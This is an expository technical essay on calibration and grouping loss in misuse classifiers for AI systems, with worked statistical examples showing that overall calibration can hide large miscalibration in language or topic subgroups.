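# Grouping loss in calibrated misuse classifiers: does good overall calibration hold within prompt subgroups?

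## Misuse classifiers, their scores and the meaning of calibration

A misuse classifier is a model that reads a prompt before it reaches an AI system and outputs the probability that the prompt is a harmful request. The classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that 30% of the prompts that score 0.3 are harmful. A classifier can be calibrated over all prompts together and still be miscalibrated for every kind of prompt. Suppose 1,000 English prompts and 1,000 Bengali prompts all score 0.3, and 100 of the English ones and 500 of the Bengali ones are harmful. Overall, 600 of the 2,000 prompts are harmful, which is exactly 30%, but the score is three times the real rate for English and far below the real rate of 50% for Bengali. Grouping loss measures this variation among prompts with the same score. The question is whether good overall calibration is evidence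 of good calibration within individual languages, domains and request types.

### How a guard model produces a score

Some misuse classifiers are small statistical models. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), for example, describes a logistic model for Bangla prompts trained on only 1,664 rows. Most of the classifiers in recent studies are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge text against a safety policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these models. Its model is given a list of prohibited categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages (prompt classification, which is what a misuse classifier does) or the assistant's replies (response classification). The model's answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces in one step, so the probability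 of that first token can serve as the score.

Before it produces a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token. To get a score, researchers keep the logits of the two answer tokens, ignore all the others, and rescale so that the two probabilities add up to one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, both do this:

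$$S = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With a logit of 3 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", S is about 0.73. S depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, with the other 0.92 spread over unrelated words, still has an S of 0.75.

*ShieldGemma* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2024) adds two adjustable constants to the formula, one that sharpens or flattens the score and one that pulls it towards one half, but its reported results use settings that switch both off. The model judges each type of harm separately, and the team takes the highest of the resulting probabilities as the overall score. Even if each probability were correct, the highest could understate the chance that the prompt breaks at least one rule.

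*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes LLaDA-Guard, a model that estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then converts the ratio into a probability that the text is unsafe. The conversion assumes that harmful and benign prompts are equally common. If only one prompt in 100 is harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 8%, even when the ratio is exactly right.

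These methods all produce a score between 0 and 1, but the score doesn't necessarily match how often prompts with that score are harmful. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their tests because they thought those services' scores could not simply be read as probabilities. In the same year, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation. Testing whether scores can be read as probabilities requires comparing them with labelled prompts.

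### What the scores are for

An operator can block a prompt, send it to a human reviewer, or let it through and log the score. In its developer guide, OpenAI suggests all three, along with action against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged content, and advises against treating a score as an automatic decision to block. The system in *BanglaVeilGuard*, for example, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Below that, it asks for review if the probability of the most likely class is 0.55 or less, and lets the prompt through otherwise. A second setting refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.35 or higher, for operators who would accept more false alarms to catch more harmful prompts.

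A threshold like 0.43 has a clear meaning only if the score is a probability of harm, and some scores with similar names are not. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each model response, one for the probability of harm and one for its severity, and a response can be high on one and low on the other. Ding and colleagues use the word "calibrated" for a score from 0 to 100 that tracks severity. A serious threat and a mild insult differ in severity but can be equally certain to break the rules, so a severity score can be accurate without being calibrated as a probability, which is the sense that matters for grouping loss.

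### Measuring calibration

Write Y for the label of a prompt, 1 if harmful and 0 if benign, and C for the observed rate at a score, meaning the fraction of harmful prompts among those that share it. Calibration is then the condition

$$C(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

The probability on the left depends on which prompts the classifier receives. Calibration is therefore a property of a classifier together with a set of prompts, and the same classifier can be calibrated on one set but not on another.

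Few prompts share the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of prompts in each bin:

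$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert$$

N is the total number of prompts, and for bin b, n is the number of prompts, ȳ the fraction that is harmful and s̄ the average score. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between score and label over single prompts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(S_i - Y_i)^2$$

Take a toy classifier that has scored 20 prompts and only ever outputs 0.2 or 0.8.

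| Score | Prompts | Harmful | Observed rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each bin holds half of the prompts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. For the Brier score, the three harmful prompts in the first row contribute 0.8² each and the seven benign ones 0.2² each, for a total of 2.2. The second row adds 1.0. Dividing the sum, 3.2, by the 20 prompts gives a Brier score of 0.16.

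### Confidence in the label and the probability of harm

Most studies of guard models report a different ECE from the one above. They turn the score into a predicted label, harmful if S is at least 0.5 and benign otherwise, and define confidence as the probability of that label, so a score of 0.2 becomes a confidence of 0.8 in "benign". Then they compare confidence with accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models on twelve datasets this way and found most of the models overconfident. Hu (2026) used the same method in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators. Lek and colleagues calculate ECE from confidence but the Brier score from the probability of harm.

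In the toy example, all 20 predictions have a confidence of 0.8. The classifier is right about 7 of the 10 prompts it calls benign and 9 of the 10 it calls harmful, so it is right 16 times out of 20, or 80%. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, and the ECE on confidence is zero. Yet the classifier understates the probability of harm by 0.1 at both of its scores.

Confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the label it predicts, so prompts scored 0.2 and 0.8 both have confidence 0.8 and fall in the same bin. If both scores are too low, the classifier is overconfident that the first prompt is benign and underconfident that the second is harmful, and the two errors cancel. If the probability of harm is calibrated, confidence is too. With bins that mirror each other around 0.5, the ECE for confidence is never larger than the ECE for the probability of harm on the same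 prompts, and it can be much smaller. A published ECE for confidence is therefore best read as a lower bound on the ECE for the probability of harm.

The cancellation is most likely when a model favours one answer, and some models do so strongly. Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on sets of items that were half harmful and half benign. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged only 10% of the benign ones. With half the items harmful, those rates imply that the model was right about 63% of the time when it passed an item and about 82% of the time when it flagged one. A stated confidence of 0.7 would be too high for the passed items and too low for the flagged ones, but an ECE computed on confidence can average out the two errors.

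*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It sorts predictions by the predicted risk itself, in ten bins from 0 to 1, so risks of 0.2 and 0.8 fall in different bins. However, its system judges responses that a language model has only begun to write, not prompts.

### Accuracy and ranking

A calibrated classifier can be useless. If 5% of all prompts are harmful, a program that gives every prompt a score of 0.05 has an ECE of zero but cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The OLMo result is a milder example. Gemma-2-9B, another model in Hu's ranking, classified 83% of the items correctly, compared with OLMo's 68%, but had a worse ECE of 0.168.

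A classifier ranks well if harmful prompts tend to score higher than benign ones, whatever the scores are. The usual measure of ranking in this field is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises, over all thresholds, what share of flagged prompts are harmful and what share of harmful prompts are flagged. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUPRC, but it can change calibration a great deal. When Hu rescaled the logits of each general-purpose model by a single constant, the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and no predicted label changed.

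The model that ranks best can therefore give mediocre probabilities. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, which covers both prompts and responses, Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC of the guard models, 94.1 out of 100, and an average ECE of 13.8. Llama Guard 3 ranked clearly worse, with an AUPRC of 87.3, but its ECE was better, at 9.5.

OpenAI promises calibrated scores in its 2024 announcement but reports its results by language as AUPRC values. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each harm category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no calibration figure. AUPRC measures how well scores rank texts, so a classifier could do well on Telugu, for example, even if all its Telugu scores were far too low.

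The Brier score reflects both calibration and how sharply a classifier separates harmful from benign prompts. Lek and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration, which is only partly right, because sharper separation also lowers it. If the toy classifier replaced its scores of 0.2 and 0.8 with the observed rates of 0.3 and 0.9, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would only fall from 0.16 to 0.15.

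### The true probability of harm

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because it is not always possible to tell from a prompt's text whether it is harmful. Q is the true probability that a prompt with given content would be labelled harmful. It is close to 1 for a request to write a phishing email to a named colleague and close to 0 for a question about the boiling point of water. Many prompts fall in between.

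One reason is that raters disagree. The ShieldGemma Team sent each example to three raters and kept the majority vote. If 60% of all possible raters would call a prompt harmful, three raters drawn at random will return a harmful majority about 65% of the time, so Q is 0.65 for that prompt.

Policies also differ. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark with five severity tiers and three strictness levels. A prompt in the second-lowest tier is unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the other two. If a dataset mixes labels from several policies and does not record which one applied, the text alone does not determine the label. Missing context can also make the label ambiguous. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or someone planning a poisoning, and a labeller who sees the rest of the conversation may decide differently from one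 who sees only the question.

Nobody observes Q directly, since each prompt normally has only one label. Huang and colleagues approximated a similar quantity by running a language model repeatedly. They generated 16 continuations of each half-written response, had a second model judge each one, and treated the unsafe share as the true risk. With only 16 samples, that estimate has a standard error of up to 0.125. The closest equivalent for prompts is to have many more raters label each one, but extra raters cannot recover an intention that the text leaves out.

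The observed rate C at a given score is the average of Q over all prompts with that score. Calibration requires only that this average equal the score. The prompts scored 0.3 might each have a true probability of 0.3, or 30% of them might be certainly harmful and 70% certainly benign. The reliability diagram would look the same in both cases.

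## Splitting the squared error into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

Like a reliability diagram, the Brier score can't show whether prompts with the same score also have the same true probability of being harmful. If 100 prompts are scored 0.3 and 30 of them are harmful, the Brier score is 0.21 whether or not their true probabilities are the same. If every true probability is 0.3, no classifier given only the prompt could be expected to do better, but if each is 0 or 1, a better classifier could reduce the error to zero. Grouping loss is the part of the error that comes from giving the same score to prompts with different true probabilities. The best-known decomposition of the Brier score, from 1973, doesn't separate grouping loss from irreducible loss, but one from 2015 does.

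### Murphy's decomposition

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Write π for the prevalence, meaning the share of harmful prompts in the whole set, and E for an average over all prompts. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{E[(C-\pi)^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

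Reliability is the average squared gap between the score and the observed rate. Lower is better, and a calibrated classifier has a reliability of zero, so "calibration loss" is a clearer name. Resolution measures how much the observed rate varies between scores, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. If prompts scored 0.9 and prompts scored 0.1 are harmful equally often, separating them adds no resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence, so it is the same for every classifier tested on the same prompts.

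Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing three Brier scores: one for the original scores, one after replacing each score with its observed rate, and one after replacing every score with the prevalence. For the toy classifier with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, where 12 of the 20 prompts were harmful, the three Brier scores are 0.16, 0.15 and 0.24. Replacing the original scores with the observed rates lowers the Brier score by 0.01, which is the reliability term. The Brier score for the observed rates is 0.09 lower than for the prevalence, and this difference is the resolution. The uncertainty is the prevalence's Brier score, 0.24, so the decomposition gives 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, the original Brier score.

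The uncertainty term makes Brier scores from different datasets hard to compare, because it depends on the prevalence of harmful prompts. A classifier that gives every prompt the prevalence as its score gets 0.25 when half the prompts are harmful and 0.0475 when 5% are. A published Brier score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent on the balanced set but slightly worse than this baseline on the other.

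Papers use different names for these terms. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses "miscalibration" for reliability and "discrimination" for resolution, while Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call resolution "sharpness". Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, splits in the same way. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

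Murphy's formula is exact when the prompts in each group share the same score. If an analyst sorts continuous scores into bins, the terms describe a classifier that outputs the bin averages. Siegert points out that these terms generally don't add up to the original Brier score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version without bins. It estimates the observed rate by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises.

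Murphy's formula uses only scores and labels, which makes it practical, but it does not include Q, the true probability for a given prompt.

### Kull and Flach's decomposition

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, noticed that none of the existing decompositions referred to the loss of the best possible model. That model would output Q for every prompt. They put Q into the formula:

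$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

To derive it, write the error on a single prompt as a sum of three steps, from the score to the observed rate, from there to the true probability, and from there to the label:

$$Y - S = (C - S) + (Q - C) + (Y - Q)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each step plus products of different steps. The products average to zero, which leaves only the squares. For a fixed prompt, S, C and Q are fixed and the label Y averages to Q, so any product containing Y − Q averages to zero. For a fixed score, S and C are fixed and Q averages to C, so the product of C − S and Q − C also averages to zero. For a fixed prompt, the last square, (Y − Q)², averages to Q(1 − Q), the variance of a label that is 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise.

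Kull and Flach illustrate the split with eight cases and a model that ignores one of the two available features. (The figures here are half of theirs because they add up the squared error over both classes.) The model gives four cases a score of 0.9. Two of those have a true probability of 1 and two of 0.5, so the observed rate is 0.75. It gives the other four cases a score of 0.3, although each has a true probability of 0.5. The Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.031 calibration loss, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible loss. A second model outputs 0.4 instead of 0.3 for the last four cases, which lowers the calibration loss to 0.016 and the Brier score to 0.235. The grouping loss stays at 0.031 because the same cases still share a score.

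How much loss is irreducible depends on what information the classifier receives. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits irreducible loss into uncertainty that facts outside the input would remove and noise that would remain even with those facts. In the household chemicals example, uncertainty about whether the user is a worried parent contributes to the irreducible loss of a classifier that reads one prompt at a time. If the classifier could also read the earlier conversation, some of that loss would disappear, or would become grouping loss if the classifier ignored the conversation.

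### Two meanings of "calibration loss"

Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, which include calibration loss but not grouping loss. The two decompositions are easy to confuse, for instance by crediting Murphy with splitting the calibration loss into parts, one of which is grouping loss.

The vocabulary invites the mistake. When Kull and Flach (2014), in *Reliability Maps*, introduced grouping loss, they were splitting the average squared distance between the score and the true probability:

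$$E[(S-Q)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2]$$

They called the left side "instance-wise calibration loss" and the first term on the right "group-wise calibration loss". In a footnote, they warned that the calibration loss in the Brier decomposition compares the score with an observed frequency instead of the true probability. A year later they renamed the left side "epistemic loss". Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls the left side "calibration loss" and therefore describes grouping loss as a component of calibration loss. His formulas are correct, but on his definition a classifier with a perfect reliability diagram can have a large calibration loss, whereas on the more common definition its calibration loss is zero.

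A calibration figure reported for a real classifier almost always compares scores with observed rates, because the true probabilities are unknown. Tasche credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that a forecast can match the observed frequencies and still differ from the true probabilities.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a related confusion in the machine learning literature. Some papers define calibration correctly but then wrongly assume that calibrated scores are close to the true probabilities. Others make this mistake in the definition itself.

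### How the two decompositions fit together

Both decompositions contain the same calibration loss. Take it away from each, and what is left must be equal:

$$\text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} = \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

Each side is the Brier score that a classifier would have after perfect recalibration, which replaces every score with its observed rate. Kull and Flach call this the refinement loss, and it equals the average of C(1 − C). The left side follows because the variance of the labels over all prompts, π(1 − π), is the average variance among prompts with the same score, C(1 − C), plus the variance of C across scores, which is the resolution. The right side follows from the same argument within a single score, where the variance of the labels, C(1 − C), is the average of Q(1 − Q) plus the variance of Q.

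So Murphy's terms fix the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss but not the share of each. A classifier may have low resolution because the prompts' labels are close to coin flips, or because it doesn't use information that is plainly in the text. The sum is still an upper limit on the grouping loss. Kull and Flach showed in 2014 that the grouping loss at a given score can't exceed C(1 − C), and that it reaches this limit when every prompt with the score is either certainly harmful or certainly benign. For the 100 prompts scored 0.3, the limit is 0.21.

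Bröcker had already derived the grouping loss without naming it. He compared two forecasts, one of which contains all the relevant information in the other, and found that the poorer forecast's resolution is lower than the richer one's by the average divergence between their calibrated versions. When Q is the richer forecast and S is the poorer one, this average divergence for squared error is exactly the grouping loss. It equals the resolution the prompts would allow minus the resolution the classifier achieves.

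Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe grouping loss as the information lost in going from the input to the score. Their example has two equally common kinds of input, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that always outputs 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.09 irreducible loss. Log-loss penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under log-loss, grouping loss is the mutual information between the label and the input given the score, which is how much seeing the full prompt would further reduce uncertainty about the label.

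Grouping loss is zero exactly when the score determines the true probability Q, even if the score is badly calibrated. A classifier can therefore reduce a long prompt to a single number without any grouping loss, for example by outputting Q itself. A classifier that always output half of Q would also have no grouping loss, but it would have a large calibration loss, which doubling its scores would remove.

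### Grouping loss as a variance

Since C is the average of Q among prompts with the same score, the average squared distance between Q and C at that score is a variance:

$$\text{grouping loss} = E[(Q-C)^2] = E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S)]$$

The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among prompts with the same score, averaged over all scores, with each score weighted by its number of prompts.

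In their 2014 paper, Kull and Flach could calculate this directly on synthetic data because they had written the formula that generated the labels and so knew Q. They trained a logistic regression on only 20 points and evaluated it on a large test set. Among test points with scores close to 0.5, the true probability averaged 0.5675, and its variance, which is the grouping loss, was 0.0101. The calibration loss there was 0.0046, less than half of the grouping loss. Among points with scores close to 0.9, the true probability averaged 0.7979 with a variance of 0.0042. The calibration loss there works out to about 0.0104, which is larger than the grouping loss. Recalibration could remove the calibration loss at both scores, but removing the grouping loss would require a new model.

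For real prompts Q is unknown, and one label per prompt is not enough to calculate its variance. It is possible, however, to observe the average of Q within a subgroup, because that is just the fraction of its prompts that are harmful. Let G be the subgroup a prompt belongs to, such as its language, and let $C_G$ be the observed rate among prompts with the same score and the same subgroup. The law of total variance says that the variance of any quantity equals the variance between group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied it to Q at a fixed score:

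$$E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S)] = \underbrace{E[(C_G - C)^2]}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S, G)]}_{\text{residual}}$$

The explained part comes from differences between subgroups, and scores and labels are enough to estimate it. The residual part comes from differences between prompts within a subgroup and still depends on the unknown Q. Because the residual part is a variance, it can't be negative, so the explained part is a lower bound on the grouping loss. Dividing the subgroups more finely can raise this bound but never lower it. The formula assumes that a prompt's text determines its subgroup, as it usually does when subgroups are defined by language. If the subgroup depends on something outside the text, such as the user's country, Q has to take that into account too.

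The explained part is zero when each score corresponds to the same rate of harm in every subgroup. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calls this condition sufficiency, written P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S), where A is the group. Tasche uses the same word for a much stronger condition, that the score captures everything relevant in the input. A classifier can satisfy the weaker condition when the groups are languages and still have a large grouping loss, for example if it gives chemistry homework the same scores as requests for synthesis routes, whatever the language.

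The explained part also has a direct meaning for anyone who checks calibration one subgroup at a time. The chain rule that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove for nested levels of information (here the score, then the score together with the language, then the whole prompt) gives

$$E[(S-C_G)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C_G-C)^2]$$

The left side is the average calibration loss within subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. The right side is the overall calibration loss plus the explained grouping loss. If the classifier is calibrated overall, all of the calibration loss within subgroups is explained grouping loss.

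### A worked example in English and Swahili

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has scored 1,000 prompts in two languages and outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. We assume the observed rates have no sampling error.

| Score | Language | Prompts | Harmful | Observed rate | Rate minus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | English | 500 | 70 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | Swahili | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
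| 0.7 | English | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | Swahili | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | +0.15 |

Of the 600 prompts that score 0.2, 120 (20%) are harmful, and of the 400 that score 0.7, 280 (70%) are harmful. The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, so its calibration loss and ECE are zero.

Overall, 400 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful. Murphy's other terms are

$$\text{uncertainty} = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

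$$\text{resolution} = 0.6 \times (0.2-0.4)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.7-0.4)^2 = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06$$

The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.18. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same result. They add up to 96 for the prompts scored 0.2 and 84 for those scored 0.7, and (96 + 84) / 1,000 = 0.18.

Calculating the grouping loss explained by language starts with the variance between languages at each score. At a score of 0.2, five sixths of the prompts are English and one sixth are Swahili. At 0.7, three quarters are English and one quarter are Swahili.

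$$\text{at } 0.2: \quad \tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.06^2 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.30^2 = 0.003 + 0.015 = 0.018$$

$$\text{at } 0.7: \quad \tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.05^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.15^2 = 0.0019 + 0.0056 = 0.0075$$

$$\text{explained grouping loss} = 0.6 \times 0.018 + 0.4 \times 0.0075 = 0.0138$$

This looks tiny next to a Brier score of 0.18, but it is a squared quantity. Its square root is about 0.12, so the typical gap between a score and the real rate for that language is about 12 percentage points. The ECE within each language is easier to read:

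$$\text{English: } \frac{500 \times 0.06 + 300 \times 0.05}{800} = 0.056 \qquad \text{Swahili: } \frac{100 \times 0.30 + 100 \times 0.15}{200} = 0.225$$

At each score, 500 English prompts are rated 0.06 too high and 100 Swahili prompts are rated 0.30 too low. The errors cancel exactly because the Swahili error is five times as large, for a fifth as many prompts.

Squaring increases the imbalance between English and Swahili. The calibration loss is 0.0032 within English and 0.0563 within Swahili. Their average, weighted by the number of prompts, is 0.0138, as the identity for subgroups requires. Swahili prompts are a fifth of the total but account for more than four fifths of the explained grouping loss.

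The classifier is so miscalibrated on Swahili prompts that giving them all the same score would be more accurate. Of the 200 Swahili prompts, 135 (67.5%) are harmful. Scoring them all 0.675 would give a Brier score of 0.219, compared with 0.245 for the classifier's own scores. Those scores do rank Swahili prompts usefully, since prompts scored 0.7 are harmful more often than prompts scored 0.2, but the miscalibration outweighs this benefit. An operator who read 0.2 as "probably harmless" would be wrong on half of the Swahili prompts with that score.

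If the classifier output the observed rate for each combination of score and language (0.14, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85), its Brier score would fall by 0.0138, to 0.1662. The remaining 0.1662 is residual grouping loss plus irreducible loss, and we can't tell from the table how much there is of each. The same 1,000 labels are compatible with both a total grouping loss of 0.0138 and one of 0.18. The total is 0.0138 if all prompts in the same row have the same true probability, which makes the residual zero, and 0.18 if every prompt is either certainly harmful or certainly benign, which makes the irreducible loss zero.

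Using more subgroups would narrow that range by raising its lower end. Suppose the 500 English prompts scored 0.2 consist of 250 coding questions, 4% of them harmful, and 250 questions about medicines, 24% of them harmful. The average is still 14%, so the table doesn't change. But each half is 0.10 away from the average for its row, which adds 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.005 to the explained part and raises it to 0.0188. An audit by language alone would show only an English gap of 0.06 at that score, although the score is 0.16 too high for coding questions and 0.04 too low for questions about medicines.

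## What a calibration figure for all prompts together rules out

Good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration within subgroups. Calibration fixes only the average true probability of the prompts at each score, and many different sets of true probabilities have the same average. Perfect overall calibration does limit how wrong the scores can be for a large subgroup, but it often rules out no errors for a small one.

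### Calibrated classifiers with wrong scores

The simplest counterexample is the calibrated but useless classifier from earlier, which scores every prompt at the prevalence, 0.05. If 40% of explosives questions and 0.1% of cooking questions are harmful, that score is one eighth of the actual rate for explosives and fifty times the actual rate for cooking.

A classifier can be calibrated and highly accurate and still give every input the wrong probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues constructed one that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. Among inputs with a score of 0.2, the true probability is sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but it averages 0.2 and stays below 0.5. Among inputs with a score of 0.7, the true probability averages 0.7 and never falls below 0.5. The score and the true probability are always on the same side of 0.5, so no classifier could predict the labels more accurately.

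The errors can be large. Among prompts with a score of 0.2, half can have a true probability of 0 and half 0.4. Among those with a score of 0.7, half can have a true probability of 0.5 and half 0.9. The accuracy is also optimal only for a threshold of 0.5. BanglaVeilGuard's stricter setting refuses prompts with scores of 0.35 or higher, so an operator using it would let through every prompt with a score of 0.2 and a true probability of 0.4, which is above the threshold.

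Perez-Lebel and colleagues also give a version of the example that is closer to a real neural network. The last layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and the score depends only on a weighted sum of them. Many different inputs have the same sum and therefore the same score. In the example, the true probability is above the score for half of these inputs and below it for the other half. The differences cancel, so the classifier stays calibrated. Guard models compute their scores in the same way, because each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, and so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum. If a prompt's language changes the true probability but not that sum, the classifier has grouping loss.

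### How far the rate in a subgroup can be from the score

Suppose a classifier is calibrated at score s, and a subgroup makes up a share w of the prompts with that score. Write r for the fraction of harmful prompts in the subgroup and r′ for the fraction among the other prompts. Calibration requires

$$w\,r + (1-w)\,r' = s$$

Since r′ must be between 0 and 1, r has limits too:

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s-1+w}{w}\right) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{s}{w}\right)$$

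The table gives the possible range of r for four scores.

| Subgroup's share of prompts at the score | Score 0.02 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0–0.022 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.89–1 |
| 50% | 0–0.04 | 0–0.40 | 0–1 | 0.80–1 |
| 10% | 0–0.20 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 1% | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Among prompts with a score of 0.2, a subgroup that makes up 90% must have a harmful rate between 0.11 and 0.22, but a subgroup that makes up 10% can have any rate. Out of 1,000 prompts with that score, 200 are harmful, and they could include all 100 prompts in the small subgroup or none of them. In general, overall calibration doesn't limit a subgroup's rate if its share w of the prompts at score s is no larger than either s or 1 − s. The limits are tighter for scores near 0 or 1, but a subgroup with 10% of the prompts at 0.02 could still have a harmful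 rate of 0.2, ten times its score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a group of patients with a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, compared with 20% of the other. The two subgroups must be the same size for the overall rate to be 60%, and two equal subgroups with that overall rate can't differ more than this.

The share w is the subgroup's share of the prompts at one score, not of all traffic. An operator can count it without labels if each prompt's subgroup is known. In the earlier English and Swahili example, Swahili prompts were one sixth of those with a score of 0.2. Calibration alone is consistent with any Swahili rate from 0 to 1, but only with an English rate between 0.04 and 0.24. The actual rates in the example were 0.50 for Swahili and 0.14 for English. If a classifier isn't perfectly calibrated, the same formulas hold with the observed rate C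 in place of s.

### What a low Brier score or a low ECE adds

A low Brier score limits the grouping loss, because the grouping loss can't exceed the average of C(1 − C), which can't exceed the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.05, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the true probability and the observed rate is therefore at most √0.05, or about 0.22. But this is an average over all prompts, and the gap can be larger within a subgroup. For a subgroup that makes up half of all prompts, it could be as large as √(0.05/0.5), or about 0.32. For a tenth it could be 0.71, and for a twentieth or less the Brier score gives no limit.

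Suppose a classifier gives 100,000 prompts a score of 0.02, and 2,000 of them are harmful. Only 1,000 of the prompts are in Khmer, but half of those are harmful. The other 99,000 include 1,500 harmful prompts, a rate of 1.5%. The Khmer prompts add only 0.01 × 0.48², or about 0.0023, to the grouping loss. The Brier score is 0.0196, the same as it would be if every language had a rate of 2%. Yet a quarter of all the harmful prompts are in Khmer, and the score understates the rate of harm among Khmer prompts by a factor of 25.

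The overall ECE is also related to the ECEs of the subgroups. Take a bin b and let g run over the subgroups. The gap for the whole bin is the sum of the subgroups' gaps, weighted by their numbers of prompts, and the triangle inequality says that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes:

$$n_b\,\lvert \bar{y}_b-\bar{s}_b\rvert=\Big\lvert\sum_g n_{b,g}\,(\bar{y}_{b,g}-\bar{s}_{b,g})\Big\rvert\;\le\;\sum_g n_{b,g}\,\lvert\bar{y}_{b,g}-\bar{s}_{b,g}\rvert$$

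Adding up the bins and dividing by the total number of prompts N gives

$$\text{ECE}\;\le\;\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\text{ECE}_g$$

The overall ECE is never larger than the weighted average of the subgroup ECEs. The two are equal only if, within each bin, no two subgroups are miscalibrated in opposite directions. If the overall ECE is high, at least one subgroup must have an ECE at least as high, but a low overall ECE doesn't show whether any particular subgroup is well calibrated. In the English and Swahili example, the overall ECE was 0 and the weighted average was 0.09.

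Even the weighted average of subgroup ECEs can hide poor calibration in a small subgroup. In the Khmer example, the average is just under 0.01, which looks excellent, but the ECE for Khmer is 0.48. An auditor needs to see each subgroup's ECE as well as the average.

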